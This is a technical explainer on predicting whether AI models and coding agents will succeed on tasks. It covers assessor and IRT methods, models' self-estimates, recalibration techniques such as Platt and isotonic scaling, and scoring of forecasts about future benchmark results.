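In an example from PredictaBoard, system A answers 66% of questions correctly and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132. System B answers 50% correctly, but its assessor scores 0.029. The simple formula gives 0.41 for A's assessor and 0.88 for B's. A user who can send some questions elsewhere might prefer system B because its failures are easier to avoid.

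Judging pairs of models and assessors by prediction alone would favour a model that always fails, since its results are perfectly predictable. PredictaBoard's main measures therefore combine prediction with performance. The accuracy-rejection curve shows the model's accuracy on the remaining questions as the user rejects more of those with a low forecast chance of success. The predictably valid region is the largest share of questions that the user can accept while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit, such as 5%, 10% or 20%.

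In the earlier example of 100 tasks, the two-level forecaster has a predictably valid region of 50% at a limit of 10%, because the model fails 5 of the 50 easy tasks. The overconfident ranker scores 60%, because it gave its highest forecast to exactly the 60 tasks that the model solved. The measure depends only on the order of the forecasts and uses the results to find the best cut-off. A user who must choose the cut-off in advance also needs calibration, because trusting the ranker's stated probabilities would mean accepting all 100 tasks.

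### Forecast coding agents on new tasks and benchmarks

Coding agents are harder to predict than models that answer questions, because an agent takes many steps and its success also depends on the code it works with. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) adapts IRT to predict an agent's result on a single task. Its data cover 74 models, from GPT-3.5 to leading models of early 2026 such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6.

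The method first estimates each task's difficulty from the results of many agents. It then fits a linear model to predict difficulty from features of the task. Some features come from an embedding, and others are ratings by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 of properties such as how much of the code an agent must understand. To forecast whether an agent will succeed on a new task, the method combines the task's predicted difficulty with the agent's known ability.

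Ge and colleagues tested the method on four coding benchmarks, repeatedly training on four-fifths of a benchmark's tasks and forecasting results on the rest. The table compares the AUROC of predictors that use ratings with two reference points. The lower one uses each agent's average success rate as its forecast for every task. The upper one is an IRT model fitted to data that include the results it forecasts.

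| Benchmark | Agent's average only | Task description and code | Also tests and solution | Fit that has seen the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.797 | 0.845 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.713 | 0.774 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.796 | 0.799 | 0.932 |

The AUROCs in the first column are well above 0.5 only because the results pool strong and weak agents, so the improvement over that column matters more than the absolute values. The full set of ratings raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.13 over the first column.

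Benchmark designers have a reference solution and tests for each task, but someone about to give an agent a new problem usually has neither. On GSO, where agents must make programs run faster, ratings based only on the task and the existing code predicted success no better than the agent's average success rate did. On Terminal-Bench, adding the tests and the solution barely improved predictions.

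Forecasts for new agents were much better. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC was 0.930, compared with 0.852 for a baseline that used other agents' average success rate on each task as the forecast. On Terminal-Bench, the figures were 0.923 and 0.839. However, these agents were new combinations of models and scaffolds that had already appeared separately in the training data, so the method can't forecast a newly released model's success until that model has some results.

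Success was harder to predict on new benchmarks. When Ge and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and forecast the fourth, forecasts using ratings had an AUROC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with 0.571 and 0.637 for forecasts based only on each model's average. Embeddings did slightly worse than ratings on both, although they had done slightly better on SWE-bench Pro when the training data included other tasks from it. This supports ADeLe's finding that explicit ratings are more useful on unfamiliar tasks.

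The study measured only discrimination, and there is reason to doubt that the probabilities are calibrated. The method treats the predicted difficulty as exact, so its forecasts are likely to be too extreme, as they are when a curve for a typical task is applied to a random task.

The method can also misjudge the overall difficulty of a new benchmark. Among tasks that at least one agent solved, Ge and colleagues estimate that the average GSO task is 3.8 units harder than the average SWE-bench Verified task. An agent with a 50% chance of solving the average SWE-bench Verified task would have about a 2% chance of solving the average GSO task. If a predictor missed this difference, its forecasts for GSO would be far too high, but its AUROC would be unchanged because raising every forecast by the same number of units preserves their order.

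### Ask the model before and after the attempt

A model's own estimate needs no training data, so a forecaster can use it on any task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates for GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Before each attempt, a copy of the model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run or change it. After the attempt, another copy examined the proposed solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. In a variant, the researchers told this second copy to look for bugs first.

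| Model and success rate | Time of estimate | Average forecast | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
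| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

All nine Brier scores are worse than the 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 that would come from forecasting each model's success rate on every task. The rescaled scores for the estimates made before the attempt are about −0.5 for GPT, −3.5 for Gemini and −0.7 for Claude. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was similarly overconfident about open conjectures. Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. Before the attempts, all three models' forecasts were on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but the shared prediction was right only 13% of the time.

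Estimates made before the attempt ranked tasks slightly better than ordinary estimates made afterwards, although the later ones used more information. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success because it might get the exact name of a browser setting wrong. Its estimate rose to 82% once it had a plausible solution, but the solution failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a proposed solution draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. But with only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of the differences in AUROC is statistically significant. The 95% interval for Claude's estimates before the attempt runs from 0.49 to 0.78, so those estimates may be no better than chance.

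Looking for bugs lowered every model's ECE, but for different reasons. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for correct and incorrect solutions, so they became less overconfident without becoming more informative. Gemini's fell by 18 points for incorrect solutions and 5 for correct ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. This suggests those two models found some real errors, though the differences could be due to chance.

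Each model estimated its chance of success before and after the attempt. Taking the higher of the two estimates gave better discrimination but worse calibration than taking the lower. For GPT, the higher estimate had an AUROC of 0.68 and an ECE of 0.44, while the lower had an AUROC of 0.57 and an ECE of 0.32. Claude showed the same pattern.

A model's estimates during an attempt can become better calibrated while getting worse at distinguishing the tasks it will solve from those it will fail. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through. This brought it closer to the 27% success rate, and ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.21. But the forecasts fell about as much on tasks that Claude went on to solve as on those it failed, and AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

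### Ask about effort as well as confidence

Asking a model how confident it is may not be the best way to use its knowledge of its own performance. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared models' self-ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, of seven qualities, including confidence, effort, ability and how pleasant the task was. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on standard and hard sets of tasks. The models gave the main ratings after answering, and the researchers used those ratings directly, without training a predictor.

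On the hard tasks, the best rating for each model had a higher AUROC than confidence, by 6.7 percentage points for proprietary models and 8.9 for open ones. These gains are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers chose the best of seven ratings using the same results used to measure the gains. But the effort rating was best more often than any other, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

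The researchers also split the Brier score into calibration error and resolution. On average across the models, effort had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution on both sets of tasks. Confidence had reasonable resolution but a much higher calibration error. Ratings of pleasantness had a fairly low calibration error only because they stayed close to the average, much like the constant forecaster's predictions.

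To use the effort ratings as probabilities, the researchers reversed the scale, so that low effort counted as a high chance of success, and standardized the ratings. The calibration result therefore depends partly on this conversion. To interpret "effort 3 out of 10" for a particular model, a forecaster needs to know how often that model succeeded after giving that rating.

Effort was usually the most informative rating for tasks that required reasoning, while ability and confidence were more informative for tasks that mainly required recalling facts.

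A separate experiment tested whether such ratings are useful before an attempt by letting models decline a question after considering their confidence, effort or ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 28.2% of the hard questions correctly when it had to answer them all. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 35.2% after considering confidence and 39.4% after considering effort. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 53.0%, although its ratings before the attempt helped predict its failures. A model may not act on a useful self-estimate, so a developer may do better to apply a cut-off to the ratings.

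An assessor can also learn from the model's own ratings. On the hard tasks, a predictor trained on all seven ratings had a higher AUROC than one trained on confidence alone, by 0.107 for proprietary models and 0.169 for open models. Averaging the ratings made predictions worse. Training a predictor on the ratings improves ranking but requires past results, so it loses the main advantage of self-estimates.

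### Compare the two sources on a new benchmark

The assessor study and the self-estimate study both used SWE-bench Pro, so their results can be roughly compared. Ge and colleagues' assessor had an AUROC of 0.735 without seeing tests or solutions, while three models' own estimates before the attempt had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64. But the assessor's figure pools many agents, and forecasts based only on each agent's average reached 0.656. The self-estimates cover one model at a time, so their baseline is 0.5. The assessor therefore improved on its baseline by 0.08, which is within the self-estimates' range of 0.03 to 0.14.

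Older evidence favours assessors more clearly. PredictaBoard cites a 2024 study by Schellaert and colleagues in which an assessor predicted results on more than 100 tasks better than the models' own confidence did. A fair test for current models would have to compare assessors with the models' own confidence on the same tasks, separately for each model.

The case for assessors is stronger if the forecaster needs probabilities. An assessor trained on the results of a model that solves 22% of similar tasks is unlikely to forecast 99% for nearly all of them, as Gemini did. This advantage shrinks on a new benchmark because the success rate may be very different. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on reasoning tests with low demands and below 15% on tests with high ones. A predictor that relies on the old success rate will miss such a change, but one that uses ADeLe's ratings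 can detect it if the ratings cover what makes the new tasks harder.

Self-estimates don't depend on a training benchmark, but they are less reliable on harder tasks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that larger models' confidence was fairly close to their success rates on standard tasks but still much too high on hard ones. A forecaster who checked a model's estimates only on easy tasks would trust them too much on hard ones.

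Asking a model how well it will do on a whole set of cases doesn't reliably reveal the new success rate either. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small open models, all much older than today's leading models. Across 31 datasets, the models predicted facts such as a person's income from other data about that person. Their ratings of their own skill were a relatively poor guide to their performance. The researchers could estimate it better from the pattern of the models' predictions, even without knowing which predictions were correct.

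A small trial on the new benchmark is a more direct way to find the success rate. If a model can solve 20% of the tasks, testing it on 50 randomly chosen tasks will typically estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points. The tasks should come from the new benchmark because results on related tasks can mislead. Ren and colleagues found that 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's AUROC was between datasets, and the other 81% was between different questions about the same dataset.

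## Recalibrate the forecasts without losing their ranking

A small trial can show that a forecaster's probabilities are too high or too low for a particular model. To recalibrate, the analyst uses such results to fit a mapping from stated probabilities to better ones, then applies it to new forecasts. A mapping that keeps different forecasts different and in the same order doesn't change AUROC or resolution, so it can improve calibration without harming the ranking. The greater risk is that the mapping becomes outdated as models improve.

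### Fit on one set of results and test on another

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect forecasts whose outcomes are known, and divide them into two sets.
2. Fit the mapping to the first set.
3. Apply it to the second set, and compare the Brier score, calibration error and AUROC before and after.
4. If the scores improve, refit the mapping to all the results and use it on new forecasts.

An analyst with few results can use all of them for fitting, provided each forecast is corrected by a mapping fitted without it. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, split their cases into random halves, fitted a mapping to each half and applied it to the other. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, left out one question at a time and fitted the mapping to the rest.

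The split between fitting and test data should match how the forecasts will be used. An analyst who plans to forecast new models should hold out whole models, preferably the most recent ones. A random split puts results from the same models in both sets, so it can't show whether the mapping works for a new model.

### Four mappings

Most mappings work on log-odds, written $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. *Platt scaling*, which John Platt proposed in 1999, stretches and shifts them:

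$$\hat{p} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(p) + b\bigr)$$

A slope $a$ below 1 pulls forecasts together, and a slope above 1 spreads them out. A negative $b$ lowers every forecast; for example, $b = -0.69$ halves the odds. The analyst chooses the $a$ and $b$ that give the best log score on past results. With 100 results and success rates near 50%, the estimated level is typically off by about 5 percentage points, so one or two hundred results are enough for a useful correction.

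*Temperature scaling* has only one parameter, $T$:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\bigl(\text{logit}(p)/T\bigr)$$

A temperature above 1 moves forecasts towards 50%, and a forecast of 50% stays the same at any temperature. Fitting one parameter takes less data than fitting two, but the method can't correct a forecaster who is too optimistic about easy and hard tasks alike.

*Shrinkage towards the base rate* averages the log-odds of the forecast and the base rate $\pi$:

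$$\hat{p} = \sigma\bigl(\alpha\,\text{logit}(p) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{logit}(\pi)\bigr)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the forecasts don't change, and with $\alpha = 0$ every forecast becomes the base rate. An analyst who picks $\alpha$ in advance needs only enough results to estimate the base rate.

*Isotonic regression* has no fixed formula. It finds the values that minimize

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{p}_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{p}_i \le \hat{p}_j \text{ whenever } p_i \le p_j$$

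where $y_i$ is the outcome. As in the decomposition of the Brier score, the solution averages neighbouring results that are out of order, which produces flat steps. The result, as *Doubly robust inference via calibration* (2024) notes, is perfectly calibrated on the data used to fit it. Each step needs its own evidence. If a step should be accurate to about 5 points, it needs about 100 results, so ten steps need about 1,000.

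### Which mappings preserve the ranking

AUROC depends only on whether the success in each success-failure pair had a higher, lower or equal forecast. If a mapping $g$ is strictly increasing, then $g(p) > g(q)$ exactly when $p > q$, and ties remain ties, so applying $g$ to every forecast can't change AUROC.

Resolution depends only on the size and success rate of each group of cases that share a forecast. If $g$ gives different values to different forecasts, the groups contain the same cases as before, so resolution can't change either. This holds even if $g$ reverses the order of the forecasts, which is why the perverse forecaster had the same resolution as the two-level forecaster.

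Temperature scaling and partial shrinkage are always strictly increasing, but Platt scaling is strictly increasing only if its slope is positive. A slope of zero makes all forecasts the same, and a negative slope reverses their ranking. A negative slope can occur when an analyst fits the scaling to only a few results from a weak forecaster. Paganelli and colleagues prevented both problems by using a version of Platt scaling that requires a positive slope.

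A mapping loses information only when it merges forecasts that used to differ. Merging two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ cases, with success rates $o_1$ and $o_2$, lowers resolution by

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{N(n_1+n_2)}\,(o_1-o_2)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of all cases. The loss is zero if the groups had the same success rate. AUROC can move either way. If the two groups had neighbouring forecasts, merging lowers AUROC when the higher forecast had the higher success rate, and raises it when the order was wrong.

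Isotonic regression merges forecasts only where their results are out of order or equal. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the new ROC curve is the convex hull of the old one, which is the old curve with its dents filled in. AUROC therefore can't fall on the data used for fitting. It can fall on new tasks if some results were out of order by chance and the merged forecasts had ranked the tasks correctly.

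### Eight forecasts under six mappings

In an invented example, a forecaster assigns each of eight probabilities to ten tasks. The model solves 32 of the 80 tasks (40%), but the average forecast is 55%. The table shows the fitted temperature ($T$ = 1.52) and Platt ($a$ = 0.84, $b$ = −0.71) mappings, shrinkage halfway to the base rate, isotonic regression, two bins, and full shrinkage.

| Original | Solved | Temperature | Platt | Half shrinkage | Isotonic | Two bins | Full shrinkage |
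|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 of 10 | 29% | 13% | 29% | 10% | 22.5% | 40% |
| 30% | 2 of 10 | 36% | 19% | 35% | 20% | 22.5% | 40% |
| 40% | 4 of 10 | 43% | 26% | 40% | 30% | 22.5% | 40% |
| 50% | 2 of 10 | 50% | 33% | 45% | 30% | 22.5% | 40% |
| 60% | 4 of 10 | 57% | 41% | 50% | 40% | 57.5% | 40% |
| 70% | 6 of 10 | 64% | 50% | 56% | 55% | 57.5% | 40% |
| 80% | 5 of 10 | 71% | 61% | 62% | 55% | 57.5% | 40% |
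| 90% | 8 of 10 | 81% | 76% | 71% | 80% | 57.5% | 40% |
| **AUROC:** 0.734 | | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.744 | 0.682 | 0.500 |
| **Resolution:** 0.0475 | | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0444 | 0.0306 | 0 |
| **Calibration error:** 0.0325 | | 0.0284 | 0.0078 | 0.0194 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Brier score:** 0.225 | | 0.221 | 0.200 | 0.212 | 0.196 | 0.209 | 0.240 |

Temperature scaling barely helps, because the average forecast stays at 54%. Platt scaling removes about three-quarters of the calibration error, mostly through the shift. With 80 results, the slope of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.24, so we can't distinguish it from 1. The shift of −0.71 has a standard error of about 0.27, which puts it more than two standard errors from zero.

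Isotonic regression reduces the eight forecasts to six values. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) calls this count the complexity number. AUROC rises slightly and resolution falls slightly because the mapping merges neighboring forecasts whose observed success rates were in the wrong order. Isotonic regression has the best Brier score in the table, but it was fitted to the same 80 results used to score it, so its advantage over Platt scaling could easily disappear on new tasks.

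The two bins lose more than a third of the resolution but still score better than the original forecasts, because correcting the optimism improves the score more than the lost ranking worsens it. Someone who compared only those two Brier scores would approve of the binning, even though Platt scaling improves the score more and preserves the full ranking.

Caps also merge forecasts. Kevin Murphy's system never submits a probability below 5% or above 95%, which limits the damage from a confident mistake but erases the ranking among forecasts beyond each cap. Recalibration can't restore that ranking, because a single mapping gives equal forecasts the same correction.

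### Separate mappings for separate groups

An analyst might fit a separate mapping for each model, benchmark or language. Each mapping preserves the order of forecasts within its group but can move them past forecasts in other groups, so pooled AUROC can change.

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to easy tasks and 40% to hard ones, whichever model attempts them. A strong model solves 9 of 10 easy tasks and 6 of 10 hard ones, while a weak model solves 5 of the easy tasks and 1 of the hard ones. The pooled AUROC is 0.68. Recalibrating the forecasts separately for each model changes them to 90% and 60% for the strong model and 50% and 10% for the weak one, which raises the pooled AUROC to 0.81. The AUROC within each model stays the same, at 0.70 for the strong model and 0.74 for the weak one, so the whole gain comes from knowing which model is stronger.

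Bad mappings can lower the pooled AUROC. Suppose the analyst had learned the mappings from a benchmark where the weak model happened to get easier tasks, and the resulting forecasts were 60% and 20% for the strong model and 80% and 30% for the weak one. The pooled AUROC would fall to 0.56, again with no change within either model.

*Hierarchical Platt scaling* is a compromise between one mapping for everything and a separate one for each group. Kevin Murphy's version gives all groups the same slope and level, then adds an offset $\delta_s$ for each group $s$:

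$$\hat{p} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(p) + b + \delta_s\bigr)$$

The fit minimizes the total log score plus a penalty of $\lambda\sum_s \delta_s^2$. A very large $\lambda$ forces every offset to zero, and $\lambda = 0$ lets each group have its own level. For values in between, groups with more results move further from the shared level. With $\lambda = 1$ and success rates near 50%, a group with 8 results gets about half the offset it would get without the penalty, and a group with 80 gets about 91%.

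Murphy tested this on 400 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasts about world events rather than AI capabilities. The questions come from nine sources with very different base rates, from nearly 0% for a tenfold jump in some conflict statistics to 99% for one type of question about swimming records. Forecasts were scored on an index where higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50. A language model without search, given market prices and past base rates, scored 65.2 with no recalibration, 65.0 with ordinary Platt scaling and 67.9 with the hierarchical version. The 0.2 drop is within the range of chance, although Murphy writes that ordinary Platt scaling hurts this forecaster. The hierarchical gain is much clearer, and nearly all of it came from questions about data series, where base rates are most extreme. For Murphy's full system, which searches the web and averages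 five runs, neither method made a significant difference overall.

Murphy's shrinkage can change the ranking of forecasts. It shrinks a forecast more when the five runs disagree, so two questions with the same average forecast can end up with different probabilities. The adjustment is therefore not a single mapping from average forecast to final probability, so the proof for AUROC doesn't apply. In a test without market prices, the adjustment left the index at 67.8.

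### Platt scaling compared with training and prompting

Igoe and colleagues measured how much recalibration can improve a forecaster's poor score. They asked language models to estimate the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, given results from related experiments. The models were forecasting experimental findings rather than AI capabilities, but calibration can be separated from ranking in the same way. Half of the hypotheses in each of three fields were true, so a constant forecast of 50% had a Brier score of 0.25.

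The researchers also trained a family of forecasters called Ibis0 from the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, rewarding them for good scores under proper scoring rules. The table compares two of them with two leading general models, before and after Platt scaling. Calibration error here is a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
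| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 → 0.206 | 0.260 → 0.024 | 0.737 → 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 → 0.200 | 0.239 → 0.031 | 0.752 → 0.751 |
| Ibis0, states a probability directly | 0.193 → 0.192 | 0.032 → 0.017 | 0.773 → 0.772 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 → 0.171 | 0.066 → 0.021 | 0.820 → 0.819 |

Platt scaling made the general models about as well calibrated as the trained ones, using two parameters per field and about 1,000 labelled cases to fit them, compared with 96,000 cases in the training set. It could not give them the trained classifier's better ranking, which explains why Opus 5 still scored 0.200 against the classifier's 0.171. AUROC changed slightly because each half of the data had its own mapping, which changed how a few cases in one half ranked against cases in the other. Resolution measured with ten fixed bins also changed by up to 0.004 as forecasts crossed bin edges, although the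 underlying resolution within each half could not have changed.

When Igoe and colleagues instead prompted the models to start from a prior probability of 50%, calibration improved modestly but discrimination got worse. A prompt makes the model produce new forecasts rather than rescaling the old ones, so their order may change. But the prompt requires only the base rate, while Platt scaling requires labelled results from the same field.

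Recalibration has had mixed results on other forecasts of world events. In two quarterly tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of AI forecasters by an average of 0.016 on yes/no questions. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that scores worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542, with a slope of $\sqrt{3}$ taken from earlier work. That slope turns a forecast of 70% into 81%. It suits forecasters who stay too close to 50%, but the correction was apparently too large for the forecasters in this paper. Since the scaling preserves the order of the forecasts, the entire loss came from worse calibration.

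### Success predictors carried from English to other languages

In a direct test on AI capabilities, Paganelli and colleagues trained probes on models' results on English mathematics problems, then used them in nine other languages. For Qwen3-4B, the English-trained probes had an average AUROC of 0.729, close to the 0.758 of probes trained in each language. Calibration worsened much more, with an ECE of 0.125 compared with 0.031.

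In a second experiment, the researchers used Qwen3-4B's internal state to predict the success of eight model configurations. For each configuration, they fitted one Platt mapping to the combined results from all nine languages. The average Brier score fell from 0.181 to 0.169, and AUROC did not change within any configuration. Predictors trained from the start on all ten languages with the same number of examples reached a Brier score of 0.152 because they also ranked tasks better.

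The corrections were incomplete partly because each mapping covered nine languages with different errors. For Qwen3.5-4B, ECE rose from 0.133 to 0.141, although the Brier score improved slightly. A version of gpt-oss-20b with little reasoning benefited most. Its log score fell from 2.11 to 0.58, probably because the uncorrected predictions could be as extreme as 0% or 100%.

Recalibration also changed the order between models, which matters for a router, a program that sends each problem to the model with the best forecast. When the router ignored cost, recalibration raised its success rate from 80.8% to 85.0%. But the cost saving over always using the most accurate model fell from 33.7% to 10.8%, because the router chose expensive models more often. Across all settings for the trade-off between success and cost, recalibration closed 26% of the gap to the predictors trained on ten languages.

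In the biology study, by contrast, calibration transferred to a new field much better than ranking did. When Igoe and colleagues trained the Ibis0 classifier on two fields and tested it on the third, it kept 58–86% of the improvement in calibration error but almost none of the improvement in resolution. Base rates probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Every biology field had a base rate of 50%, whereas Qwen3-4B's success rate differed widely between languages, so a mapping that set the right level for one language would be wrong for a language with a different success rate.

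### When the mapping comes from weaker models

New models also change the overall share of tasks solved. Suppose an assessor gives 80% to each of 50 easy tasks and 50% to each of 50 hard ones. An old model solves 50% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, so the analyst learns to divide the forecast odds by four. This changes 80% to 50% and 50% to 20%, which removes the calibration error for the old model.

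A stronger model then solves 80% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones. The assessor's original forecasts are now exactly right, but the analyst still applies the old mapping.

| Model | Forecasts | Average forecast | Success rate | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Original | 65% | 35% | 0.295 | 0.66 |
| Old | Recalibrated | 35% | 35% | 0.205 | 0.66 |
| New | Original | 65% | 65% | 0.205 | 0.66 |
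| New | Recalibrated | 35% | 65% | 0.295 | 0.66 |

The mapping now adds as much error as it used to remove. The recalibrated forecasts for the new model are worse than forecasting 50% for every task, which would give a Brier score of 0.25, and AUROC does not show this. If the tasks measure a harmful skill, the error is dangerous because the forecasts understate what the stronger model can do.

The old mapping can be useful without being exactly right. If the new model's true odds were half the stated ones, its success rates would be 67% and 33%, and the original and recalibrated forecasts would have the same Brier score. So in this example, the old mapping helps only if more than half of the old bias, measured in log-odds, remains.

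The correction needed differs greatly between models. In the coding-agent tests by Kaddour and colleagues, a shift that turned Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast of 99% into its success rate of 22% would turn Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of 64% into about 0.5%, far below its success rate of 27%. The direction of the correction can also differ. The models in the biology study tended to give probabilities that were too low, so a mapping learned from overconfident coding agents would have made their forecasts worse.

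An analyst can check for this problem by fitting the mapping to each successive model separately and seeing whether the shift $b$ drifts. Once a new model has some results, the analyst can keep the old slope and re-estimate only the shift. In the example above, a trial on 50 random tasks would typically cut the error in the average forecast from 30 points to about 6.

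## Forecast the results of models that do not exist yet

A trial on 50 tasks can correct the forecasts for a new model, but nobody can run one on a model that doesn't exist yet. Forecasters of future models usually predict what score the best model will reach by a certain date, or when some model will first pass a threshold, so they give a distribution over scores or dates instead of one probability of success. The calibration of these forecasts is much harder to establish because there are few outcomes and they tend to be correlated. Some published forecasts accurately predicted benchmark scores a year ahead, while most of the large errors were underestimates.

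### Coverage, sharpness and the continuous ranked probability score

Forecasters often summarize a distribution with an interval. An 80% interval should contain the result 80% of the time, and the share of results that actually fall inside such intervals is their coverage. If the interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, results should also fall above it about as often as below it. Sharpness is how concentrated the distribution is, and interval width is a simple measure of it. Unlike resolution, sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the results can still give narrow intervals.

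Coverage alone is as easy to game as ECE. Someone could reach 80% coverage without providing any information by giving an interval of 0–100% for eight benchmarks out of ten and an interval sure to miss for the other two. In 2007, the statistician Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues stated the rule most statisticians now follow, that forecasts should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rewards both qualities. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the result will be at most $x$, and $y$ is the result, then

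$$\text{CRPS} = \int \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[y \le x]\bigr)^2\,dx$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y \le x]$ is 1 if the result is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier penalty for the question "Will the result be at most $x$?", and the CRPS adds up this penalty over every possible $x$. It is a proper score, lower is better, and it has the same units as the result. For a forecast of a single number with no spread, it equals the absolute error.

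Suppose two people forecast next year's best score on a benchmark. Both give bell-shaped distributions centred on 60%, but the first person's 80% interval is 55–65% and the second's is 40–80%. The table shows how each forecast scores, in percentage points, for two possible results. It then shows each forecast's average score if real results are as spread out as the first person expects, and if they are as spread out as the second expects.

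| 80% interval | Result of 62% | Result of 78% | Average if the narrow forecast is right | Average if the wide forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55–65% | 1.3 | 15.8 | 2.2 | 10.6 |
| 40–80% | 3.7 | 11.1 | 4.0 | 8.8 |

The narrow forecast scores better than the wide one if the result is within about 7 points of 60%. A single result is weak evidence of which forecaster is better calibrated. Both intervals contain a result of 62%, and if the result is 78%, the narrow forecaster can reply that an 80% interval should miss one time in five. Over many benchmarks, the better-calibrated forecaster has the better average score. Coverage would also show the narrow forecaster's overconfidence, because if the wide forecast is right, the narrow interval contains only 25% of results.

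Forecasts of dates can also look biased if analysts score only the events that have already happened. Suppose forecasters in 2026 give calibrated distributions, centred on 2030, for when models will pass ten thresholds. In 2028, the only known dates are for thresholds that models passed early, so the forecasts will look too late. An analyst can avoid this by choosing a deadline that has passed and scoring the probability each forecaster gave that models would pass each threshold by then, including thresholds that no model has reached.

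### Fifty questions can be worth three

A surprise in AI progress usually affects many questions at once. According to Epoch AI's account of the 2025 survey, OpenAI's announcement of o3 raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% and the best on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. Before the announcement, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result. Afterwards, it was about 10% above.

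Errors can also persist from one model to the next. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the forecaster found Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 significantly better than expected, then found Opus 4.6 better than expected again. Developers build each model on what they learned from the last, so underestimating the trend once can produce several misses in a row.

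If every pair of $n$ results has correlation $\rho$, their average is as uncertain as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent results. For 50 questions with a correlation of 0.3, this is 50 / 15.7, or about 3.2. Adding more questions hardly helps, since the number can never exceed $1/\rho$, or 3.3. An analyst checking 80% intervals on 50 independent questions would know the coverage to within about 6 percentage points. With this correlation, the typical error is 22 points, so observed coverage of 60% would be quite compatible with perfect calibration.

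The formula applies to averages such as coverage and mean error. Comparing two forecasters on the same questions is easier, because a shared surprise affects both and partly cancels out.

The 2025 survey collected many forecasts of few outcomes. Some respondents gave 80% intervals, and coverage ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Across the five benchmarks, 557 of 684 intervals (81%) contained the result. This is weak evidence of good calibration because the intervals concern only five results, which provide about as much information as 2.3 independent results if their correlation is 0.3. On a sixth question, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, coverage was 58%.

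### Growth curves that fit the past equally well

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend have to choose its shape. Moss compared four shapes in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, using the IRT fit that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The first is a linear rise in ability, which means time horizons grow exponentially, doubling about every 4.3 months. A quadratic curve and a power law let growth accelerate, and a saturating curve levels off. All four had a Brier score of about 0.067 on METR's results. Their log scores for left-out results, summed over the whole dataset, differed by at most about six points.

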